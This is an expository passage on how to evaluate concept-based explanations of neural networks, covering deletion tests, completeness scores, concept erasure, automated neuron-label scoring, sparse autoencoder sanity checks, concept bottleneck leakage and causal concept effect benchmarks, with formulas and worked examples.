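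| Method | ImageNet C-Del / C-Ins | COCO C-Del / C-Ins | CelebA C-Del / C-Ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 / 0.908 | 0.632 / 0.883 | 0.365 / 0.910 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 / 0.932 | 0.691 / 0.861 | 0.604 / 0.953 |
| FACE | 0.891 / 0.969 | 0.894 / 0.971 | 0.635 / 0.971 |

Some of FACE's lead follows from how the scores are defined, because a reconstruction that preserves the predictions raises $\text{Acc}_0$, the starting point for deletion and the end point for insertion. The deletion scores are hard to compare between datasets. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the scores on CelebA are low because a choice among four classes depends on fewer features. Chance accuracy probably contributes too, since a classifier with no concepts left gives every face the same label and is still right about a quarter of the time if the classes are equally common.

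The choice of layer also matters. Fel and colleagues prove that several standard attribution methods rank concepts in the best possible order for deletion and insertion at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. The class scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so a concept adds the same amount whatever else is present. Concepts in earlier layers can interact, so the guarantee doesn't hold there.

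### Scoring one concept, or the whole set

Deletion curves need a ranked list. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, score concepts singly, which lets them compare a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature and a TCAV direction on the same scale. They treat each one as a function $a(h)$ that turns an activation $h$ into a number. Its faithfulness is the average difference $\delta$ between the model's outputs before and after an edit $\xi$, over all tokens $t$:

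$$\gamma=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta\big(g(h_t),\,g(\xi(h_t))\big),$$

where $g$ is the rest of the model. One edit adds a tiny amount of the concept. The other, ablation, makes the smallest change that brings $a(h)$ to zero. When $a(h)=v\cdot h$, the two edits are

$$h\to h+\epsilon v\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\to h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

The difference $\delta$ can be the change in the model's training loss, the KL divergence between the two sets of word probabilities, or the change in one word's score. Adding a tiny amount of the concept and measuring the change in the predicted word's score gives essentially the sensitivity used in TCAV.

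In a test on 327,680 tokens of text, 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, scored higher on average than 100 random neurons. A TCAV direction trained on harmful questions scored higher than both averages. This is weak evidence for TCAV, because it compares one hand-picked concept with averages over random features and neurons.

Each concept in a set can pass such a test while the set as a whole leaves out most of what the model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They discard the activation, keep only the concept scores $c(x)$, and train a small network $g$ to turn these back into an activation for the rest of the model, $h$. If $f$ is the full model, $y$ the correct label and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, then

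$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g\Pr[y=\arg\max h(g(c(x)))]-a_r}{\Pr[y=\arg\max f(x)]-a_r}.$$

A classifier of film reviews was right 90% of the time, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, meaning that they preserved 97% of the classifier's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. The four concepts alone therefore gave an accuracy of about 89%.

The completeness score can also show that an explanation lacks a concept that looks unimportant. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of $m$ independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. An explanation that includes all the concepts has a completeness of 1, but omitting any one of them lowers it to 0, because the answer always depends on the missing concept. TCAV might miss these concepts entirely, since adding one raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others.

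Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts, but a concept with a larger share can have a smaller effect on the output. For the film reviews, a concept built on words like "worst" and "awful" had a share of 0.280, and one built on "not" and "even" had 0.306. When the researchers added phrases typical of these concepts to every review, the "worst" phrases lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103, while the "not" phrases lowered it only to 0.364. The researchers suspect that the "not" concept helps more with mildly negative reviews.

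Completeness is no evidence that the model uses those concepts. The network $g$ can use any information in the scores, and a large enough set of arbitrary directions would preserve nearly everything in the activation.

### When two concepts overlap

All these calculations become unreliable when the concept vectors are not orthogonal. Kim and colleagues report that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal.

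A hypothetical hiring model has an activation at some layer that consists of two numbers, the first recording work experience and the second education. The model's output, the log-odds that an applicant is qualified, equals the first number, so education has no effect. A researcher estimates the education direction by subtracting the average activation for applicants without a diploma from the average for those with one, as Karvonen and Marks did for gender. In this sample, people with diplomas also have more experience, so the difference is (3, 4), which rescales to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). For experience, the researcher has better-matched examples and finds the correct direction, (1, 0).

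One applicant's activation is (2, 6), so the output is 2. Removing experience by ablation gives (0, 6) and an output of 0, a fall of 2. The applicant's value along the education direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, so removing education gives

$$(2,6)-6\,(0.6,0.8)=(-1.6,\,1.2).$$

The output falls by 3.6, so education, which the model ignores, gets a higher score than experience, the only thing it uses. The calculation is correct, but the edit removed experience along with education. The examples caused this problem. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) argues more generally that the conclusions of methods working inside the model depend on the examples used to probe it.

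### Choosing how to remove it

The ranking can also change with the method of removal. A value of zero along the education direction does not necessarily mean "no education", so some researchers replace a concept with its average value instead. If applicants average 0 along the experience direction and 5 along the education direction, both methods set experience to 0, but replacing with the average sets education to 5 rather than 0.

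| Concept removed | Output after setting it to zero | Output after setting it to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Experience | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Education | −1.6 | 1.4 |

Replacing a concept's value with the average ranks experience first, but it still wrongly gives education an effect of 0.6, and the error would be larger for an applicant further from the average. Running the test under several replacement rules is a sensible precaution. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), the concept scores for each stretch of data are shares that add up to one, so setting them all to zero gives an impossible input. The researchers also replace the scores with equal shares or with the training average, and use random and reversed rankings as controls.

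Better-controlled erasure starts by defining what counts as removed. *LEACE* (2023) requires that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than by giving one constant answer. It proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, the method uses the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

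$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. An activation equal to the average does not change. The smallest edit depends on how the activations vary, so it is usually not a right-angled projection like the one in the hiring example. The researchers also apply the edit to every layer in turn, so that later layers cannot easily rebuild the concept. They use this to measure how far language models rely on parts of speech.

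LEACE would not fix the hiring example. It has to make the average activations equal for people with and without diplomas, which includes closing the gap of 3 in the first number. As long as experience predicts education, removing information about education also removes some information about experience. A fall in the output then shows that the model uses education or something correlated with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, so erasing the concept removes less of the information the task needs. It also notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may still recover the concept from what remains. The case for linear erasure is that networks seem to store many features as directions.

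Editing an activation carries the same risk as deleting words, because the result may be one that the model never produces. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction can cause this even before a concept is removed, because PCA can yield negative values at a layer that never outputs them. In their tests on the image network EfficientNetV2, the distance from reconstructed activations to the nearest real ones was 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for K-means. K-means stays closest because it replaces each activation with the centre of a cluster, but this allows only one concept per image.

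Removing a concept may lower accuracy simply by disturbing the activations, so researchers usually compare the result with random removal, which should disturb them too. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier of bird photos had an accuracy of 76.46%. Removing the concepts that contributed most lowered it to 7.58%, while removing the same number of random concepts with a positive contribution lowered it to 27.24%. Random removal alone lowered accuracy by about 49 points, so the evidence that the ranking is informative is the additional 20-point drop from removing the top concepts. This control is imperfect because the top concepts may have larger values, so removing them may change the activations more. *FaCT* (2025) addresses a related concern that a few concepts active on every image dominate the result. It repeated the deletion test without allowing those concepts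 to be removed, and its importance scores still outperformed the alternatives.

### From the evidence to the concept

These formulas don't use the concepts' names, so swapping the labels "experience" and "education" would leave every score unchanged. A high score therefore shows that a direction matters, but not that its label is correct.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, come at the problem from the other end by checking whether a concept's score depends on the relevant part of the input. They divided 40 photos of retinas into about seven regions each, blacked out 50 different combinations of regions per photo, and recorded how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc changed. If $s_k$ is how strongly masking $k$ affects the concept's region and $\Delta y_k$ is the change in the concept's score, then

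$$\text{faithfulness}=r\big(s_k,\,|\Delta y_k|\big),$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. No diagnosis enters the test, so "faithfulness" here concerns the link from the image to the concept, whereas the deletion tests concern the link from the concept to the output.

The researchers compared MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt about each concept. For blood vessels, the vision-language model's correlations were all statistically significant, ranging from 0.58 to 0.71 across four datasets. None of its correlations for lesions or the optic disc were significant. Only three of MedSAM's twelve correlations were significant, perhaps because there were only ten photos per dataset.

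They also fitted a second model to predict the changes in concept scores from the pattern of blacked-out regions. It explained 85% of the variation for MedSAM but only 51% for the vision-language model, even though the vision-language model had more faithful vessel scores. Concept scores that change predictably therefore may not depend on the right evidence. In another test, they added a date or a hospital logo to each photo and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations, from 0 to 1. MedSAM's overlap for blood vessels was 0.66 to 0.72 with the date and only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo, although neither is related to the vessels.

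## Whether a concept's name matches what the unit encodes

A unit labelled "pets" should be active on inputs that contain pets and inactive on all others. A feature attribution doesn't imply anything like this about inputs in general, so labels need a separate test.

Testing a label requires first deciding which inputs it covers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as shorthand for a set of texts, but remark that explanations often need further explanation. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. They chose to include both.

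### Comparing a label with a unit's activity

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 published evaluation methods into one scheme. A researcher takes a set of inputs and makes two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the unit's activations, and the other records whether the labelled concept is present, according to human raters, an annotated dataset or another model. A formula, called the metric, turns the two lists into a score.

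Their example uses six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so its list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The list for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the list for "animal" has a 1 in every place. If $A$ is the set of inputs on which the unit is active and $C$ is the set that the label covers, three common metrics are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

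Recall is the share of inputs that activate the unit that the label also covers. Precision is the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is high only when these two sets of inputs are nearly the same.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

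"Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, and "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision. Of the three metrics, only IoU ranks "pet" above both. In perhaps the most common evaluation, people see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. A label as broad as "thing" would therefore score very well for almost any unit in an image model.

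The researchers then tested the metrics by making good labels worse, which should lower their scores. In the missing-labels test, they take the best label for a unit and unmark the concept in a random half of the inputs that have it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they mark the concept as present in enough random inputs to double its total, to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. It must do this both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept exactly. The table gives some of the results for real units.

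| Metric | Score falls in missing-labels test | Score falls in extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of units | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Five of 18 metrics pass: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

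Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs and its label covers those 10 plus 10 others. Half of the inputs the label covers don't activate the unit, so the label's IoU is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 99.99%, because it is wrong on only 10 inputs and correctly predicts that the unit is inactive on 99,980. Sparse autoencoder features are rarely active by design, so accuracy is a particularly poor metric for them.

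Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested metrics on units whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 and recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity scored close to correlation but is less safe in general because it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

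### Asking a language model to score the labels

Networks have far too many units for people to annotate. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the scoring. Their method, simulation scoring, checks whether a language model that knows only the label can predict the unit's activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to sparse autoencoder features in these steps:

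1. Record the feature's activation on every token of up to 50,000 fragments of web text, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and ask it for a label.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the value at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This is the label's score.

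One feature labelled "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, labelled "legal terms and court case references", scored only 0.19.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran their version on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. They reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8.

Choosing top-activating fragments for half the sample is a practical compromise. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues explain that a random sample of that size would rarely include strong activations of any but the most common features. With random fragments alone, scores fell considerably, although their features still scored higher than the alternatives they tested.

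The compromise favours labels that are too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The top fragments all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error would show only if one of the five random fragments contained "2001". If one fragment in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, and otherwise the label can get a perfect score. If a tester instead writes examples from the label, about half will contain "2001", and the measured precision will be about 0.5.

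Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing examples of each label, and they searched a large body of text for other tokens that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so a higher score did not indicate a better label. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concept to the output.

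Newer pipelines usually replace simulation with a classification task that needs less compute, in which a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the unit. A typical version uses 50 texts that activate the unit and 50 random ones that do not. This test probably also fails to catch labels that are too broad, since random texts seldom include the near misses that would expose them.

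A low score can also come from a badly written label rather than a unit that is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of the labelling with the interpretability of the unit.

### Good labels for random networks

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the randomization test once used on attribution maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and of copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether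 the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, and the gap between them was wider for the smallest models. A control in which each token received fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "nature", and the label "the word 'nature'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. It was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens in random networks, but in trained networks it became more spread out in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things.

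Defenders of sparse autoencoders emphasize this difference. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to label, and notes that the sampled features from random networks in the paper's appendix are all single-token features. The thread also quotes a 2023 test by the AI company Anthropic on a small network with random weights. Anthropic's researchers also found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the others.

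This reply is a convincing defence of the autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues agree that those trained on real models may capture much more. The average label score measures whether labels predict activations, and the labels for the random networks may well be accurate. But researchers have also used high averages to argue that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model learned. The averages still don't support that conclusion, because a network that has learned nothing can produce similar ones.

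In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. When a feature in an autoencoder is active, it adds its own direction to the reconstructed activation. In one baseline, these directions start at random and must stay close to where they began (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Google's Gemma-2-2B, labels for these features were right about 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. The restricted version scored 0.69 against the ordinary one's 0.72 at isolating known concepts in single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's factual statements.

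The "random baseline" is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Training also determines when each feature is active. A stricter baseline kept the weights that determine this fixed at random values, and only about 30% of its features had labels scoring above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The results therefore show that directions need not move far from random ones to get good labels, but they are weaker evidence that features chosen at random would do as well.

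The same researchers ran a more direct test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present all these results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

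Artificial features cannot settle whether label scores are valid, because they have no names for a language model to guess. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, met this problem when auditing a standard set of benchmarks. The label score was repeatable, averaging 0.839 over five runs on one autoencoder with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 to show a real difference. However, after allowing for the randomness of training, Chanin could not reliably use the score to distinguish four variants of one design. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, partly address the problem with a small language model in which only eight neurons per layer are active at a time. The units are known by construction, but the evidence that they have clear meanings is again a label score, of 0.866.

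Human annotations are a more independent standard. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features in vision models to attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Since an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, they let a combination of up to three features represent one attribute. The F1 score for these matches fell clearly when they replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones. The underlying vision model was trained in both cases, so this test is easier than the one Heap and colleagues used.

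A match can still be a coincidence, for instance if striped birds tend to appear against the same background. Klotz and colleagues therefore edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a belly from solid to striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. Their score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether an attribute's features are active. Suppose that in 100 edited photos the "striped" features switch on in 45 and off in 5, while the "solid" features switch off in 30 and on in none. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.40, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30 and the score is 0.70. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero. For one common design, larger autoencoders matched the bird annotations better but did much worse on the edited photos. With more features to choose from,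 it is easier to find one that merely correlates with an attribute.

### When the names come first

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names before training. One part of the model, $g$, turns an input $x$ into a score for each named concept, and another part, $f$, predicts the outcome from those scores:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

A hiring model of this kind might score each applicant for "diploma" and "experience" and base its decision on those two scores. The decision depends only on these scores because $f$ receives no other input. The names can still be misleading if a score carries information beyond its concept. Researchers call this concept leakage.

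Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the biopsy contains any hint of spread, the model can learn to encode it in small differences in the grade score. A doctor who reads that score as a tumour grade will misunderstand the recommendation.

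The simplest experiment uses two yes-or-no concepts, and the outcome is positive if at least one is present. For example, a job applicant might count as qualified if they have a diploma or experience. The table compares a clean score for "diploma" with an invented leaky one.

| Diploma | Experience | Qualified | Clean diploma score | Leaky diploma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.1 |
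| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

The leaky score, when rounded to 0 or 1, correctly indicates whether each applicant has a diploma, so a check of concept accuracy finds no errors. But the unrounded score also reveals whether the applicant has experience, and every applicant with a score above 0.25 is qualified.

Models learn such scores because doing so reduces the training error. When both parts train together, they minimize a weighted sum of the errors on the concepts and on the outcome. Leaked information reduces the error on the outcome and can do so without making the concept scores much less accurate. Parisini and colleagues found that when the concepts had little weight in training, the scores for one concept were distributed more like the outcome than like the concept. They contrast these models with "hard" models, which train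 the two parts separately and round the concept scores before passing them to $f$. By their definition, hard models cannot leak information.

### Measuring leakage

Information theory gives a way to state how much a score leaks. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$ on average. If $C_i$ is the true label for a concept, $\hat C_i$ its learned score and $Y$ the outcome, Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage from interconcept leakage:

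$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

If the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common, a true diploma label provides 0.31 bits of information about whether an applicant is qualified, while the leaky score provides 0.81 bits, which is all there is to know. The leaky score also provides one full bit about experience, while the true label provides none. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as information from outside the whole set of concepts, so the diploma score's information about experience would not count, since experience is in the set.

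Real scores are continuous and sometimes long vectors, so researchers must estimate these quantities. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their estimate depended on the classifier they used. They tested the estimate mainly on synthetic data.

Other measures do not use information theory. Impurity scores measure how well the learned scores for some concepts predict other concepts. The LEAK score, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares two simple classifiers that predict the outcome, one from the true concepts and the other from the learned scores. In the example, the best prediction from a true diploma label is right for 75% of applicants, and the best prediction from the leaky score is right for all of them. A cruder test in the same paper keeps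 only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task. If the model can still predict the outcome, the information must have leaked.

Parisini and colleagues report that their two information-based scores beat two earlier impurity scores at predicting how models respond when someone corrects a concept by hand. They treat that response as the only robust indicator of whether a concept bottleneck model is interpretable.

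### Correcting a concept by hand

A user can replace a wrong concept score with the correct value and rerun $f$. If $f$ uses the concepts as named, its accuracy should rise as the user corrects more scores.

Leakage can make an accurate correction worsen the model's prediction. For example, an applicant with experience but no diploma might have a leaky diploma score of 0.4, and $f$ might have learned to accept anyone whose diploma score is above 0.25. A recruiter who knows the applicant has no diploma changes the score to 0. This erases the hidden information about experience, and the model now rejects a qualified applicant.

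Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage can do harm but does not always do so. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that classifies animals without a concept for scales will struggle with reptiles, and a strict bottleneck prevents it from using any scales it detects. In tests on bird photographs, removing concepts reduced accuracy more in models that limit leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage while training the model to also predict well when every concept has its correct value. Models trained this way can be accurate and still improve when users correct them.

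Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that, with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong, because a hard model that lacks the concept of scales will be wrong about many reptiles, but the listed concepts still fully account for each answer it gives. The choice is between a less accurate model whose reasons are all visible and a more accurate one with some hidden reasons. The more accurate model may well be better for a bird-spotting app, but a lender that must state its actual reasons for refusing credit would have difficulty defending its use.

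Training a model to handle corrections also weakens the correction test. The model has learned to use corrected scores, so a good result is poor evidence about what the uncorrected scores contain. Concept embedding models, a popular and more accurate variant, illustrate the problem. They represent each concept by a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the concept's score determines the mix that $f$ receives. During training, some of the scores are randomly set to their true values. Parisini and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in these models, and a third kind caused by training with corrections. A correction only selects one vector of the pair, and the model computes both from the input, so the vectors can still carry information not covered by any concept's name even after a user has corrected every concept.

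## Comparing a concept's stated importance with its causal effect

Correcting concept scores by hand works only for a model built around named concepts. For other models, researchers can change the concept in the input and compare the resulting change in output with the concept's stated importance. It is hard to decide what the changed input should look like, because changing one fact about a person may change others.

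### What it means to change a concept

A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how a group of facts came about. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes, plus a noise term that stands for everything else. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. In the equations that Toker and colleagues wrote for their CVs, education depends on race, age and gender:

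$$E=\text{round}\big(0.4\,(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E\big).$$

Gender $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, race $R$ runs from 0 to 3, and age group $A$ runs from 0 to 2. Education $E$ runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and results outside that range are set to the nearer endpoint.

An intervention, written $do(G=1)$, sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. Suppose an applicant named Elena has race code 1, age code 1 and a noise term of 0.5. Her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Setting her gender to male and keeping her noise term gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's. The counterfactual applicant is a man with a master's degree, and the change in education may also affect his work experience, certificates and volunteering.

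If a hiring model gives Elena a 0.50 probability of being recommended and this man 0.58, the total effect of the change is +0.08. A man with Elena's bachelor's degree might get only 0.45, a direct effect of −0.05. The two effects can have opposite signs if the model favours women but favours master's degrees more strongly. Clara's score of 0.16 for gender came from changing only her name and her rowing club, so it is a total effect only if being a man would not have changed her education or career.

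Comparing qualified men with qualified women gives neither number. If everyone in the comparison has a master's degree, the effect of gender through education disappears. The comparison also introduces a distortion, because age raises education in these equations. The women who reached a master's therefore tend to be older than the men who did, and older applicants have more work experience. A model that gives higher scores for experience and doesn't use gender would score these women higher than the men.

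Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept on a model $f$ over a whole population. For a change in concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$, it is

$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c)],$$

where $X$ is an input that the equations generate. The individual version, ICaCE, concerns one input $x$ and keeps that input's noise values $\varepsilon$:

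$$\text{ICaCE}(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),\,\varepsilon]-f(x).$$

Goyal and colleagues showed that an explanation method can rate a concept as important when the concept only correlates with the correct answer and has no effect on the model's output. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept's direction in its activations, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

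### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

Nobody knows the equations that generate real texts, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write the counterfactuals for *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark of this kind with natural text. They began with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the edit makes the waiter friendly. The result was 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended change in 99% of the edits.

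The researchers could then feed both versions of a review to a model that predicts star ratings and record the change in its output. When service went from bad to good, BERT, a language model they had trained on the reviews, raised its rating by 1.42 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for the human raters. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore put the effect of this change at about 1.42 stars.

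An explanation method's error is the average distance between the change it predicts and the actual one:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\;M(x,c')\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of edited pairs and $M(x,c')$ is the explanation's estimate of the effect. Both effects are lists with one number per possible rating. Cosine distance compares only their directions, norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 distance (straight-line distance) depends on both.

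Most of the published methods did worse than a simple matching baseline. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, the baseline finds another customer's review with good service and the same labels for the other three aspects, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two methods equalled the baseline on any of the distances. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV, which isn't given the direction of the change or the labels for the other aspects, and whose scores don't predict a change in probability.

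In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) achieved much lower error by having language models edit the reviews. Three versions of this approach had average errors between 0.28 and 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.52 for their own improved matching method.

They also proposed order-faithfulness, a weaker requirement that suits methods whose scores have arbitrary scales. An explanation may rank one change above another only if the first has a larger true effect. They proved that counterfactuals that are right on average meet this requirement. Methods that rely only on observed data can fail it, because a hidden common cause can reverse the true order of two effects without changing that data.

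### Running the same process twice

A human editor has to guess what the customer would have written after a different meal. Toker and colleagues remove that guess in LIBERTy, their benchmark from January 2026, by building the whole process that produces each text. They generate a pair as follows:

1. Draw values for all the concepts from the equations, and record the noise terms.
2. Pick a persona (a few facts about the writer's life) and a template (an outline, in most cases taken from a real text).
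3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, persona and template.
4. Change one concept, recompute everything it affects with the same noise terms, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

GPT-4o is not given the causal graph. It runs at temperature zero, which removes random word choice that could make the two versions differ for unrecorded reasons. On its own, this setting would make GPT-4o write the same generic text for every applicant with the same concept values, so personas and templates are used to vary the text. Since everything random stays fixed between the two versions, the difference in the explained model's output is the exact individual effect for this process.

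| Dataset | Text | Model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, including department and seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CVs | Personal statement | One of three grades | 8, including education and race | 998 |

In the disease data, the answer (the disease) causes the concepts (the symptoms). Some symptoms also affect others, so removing sensitivity to light can weaken a headache.

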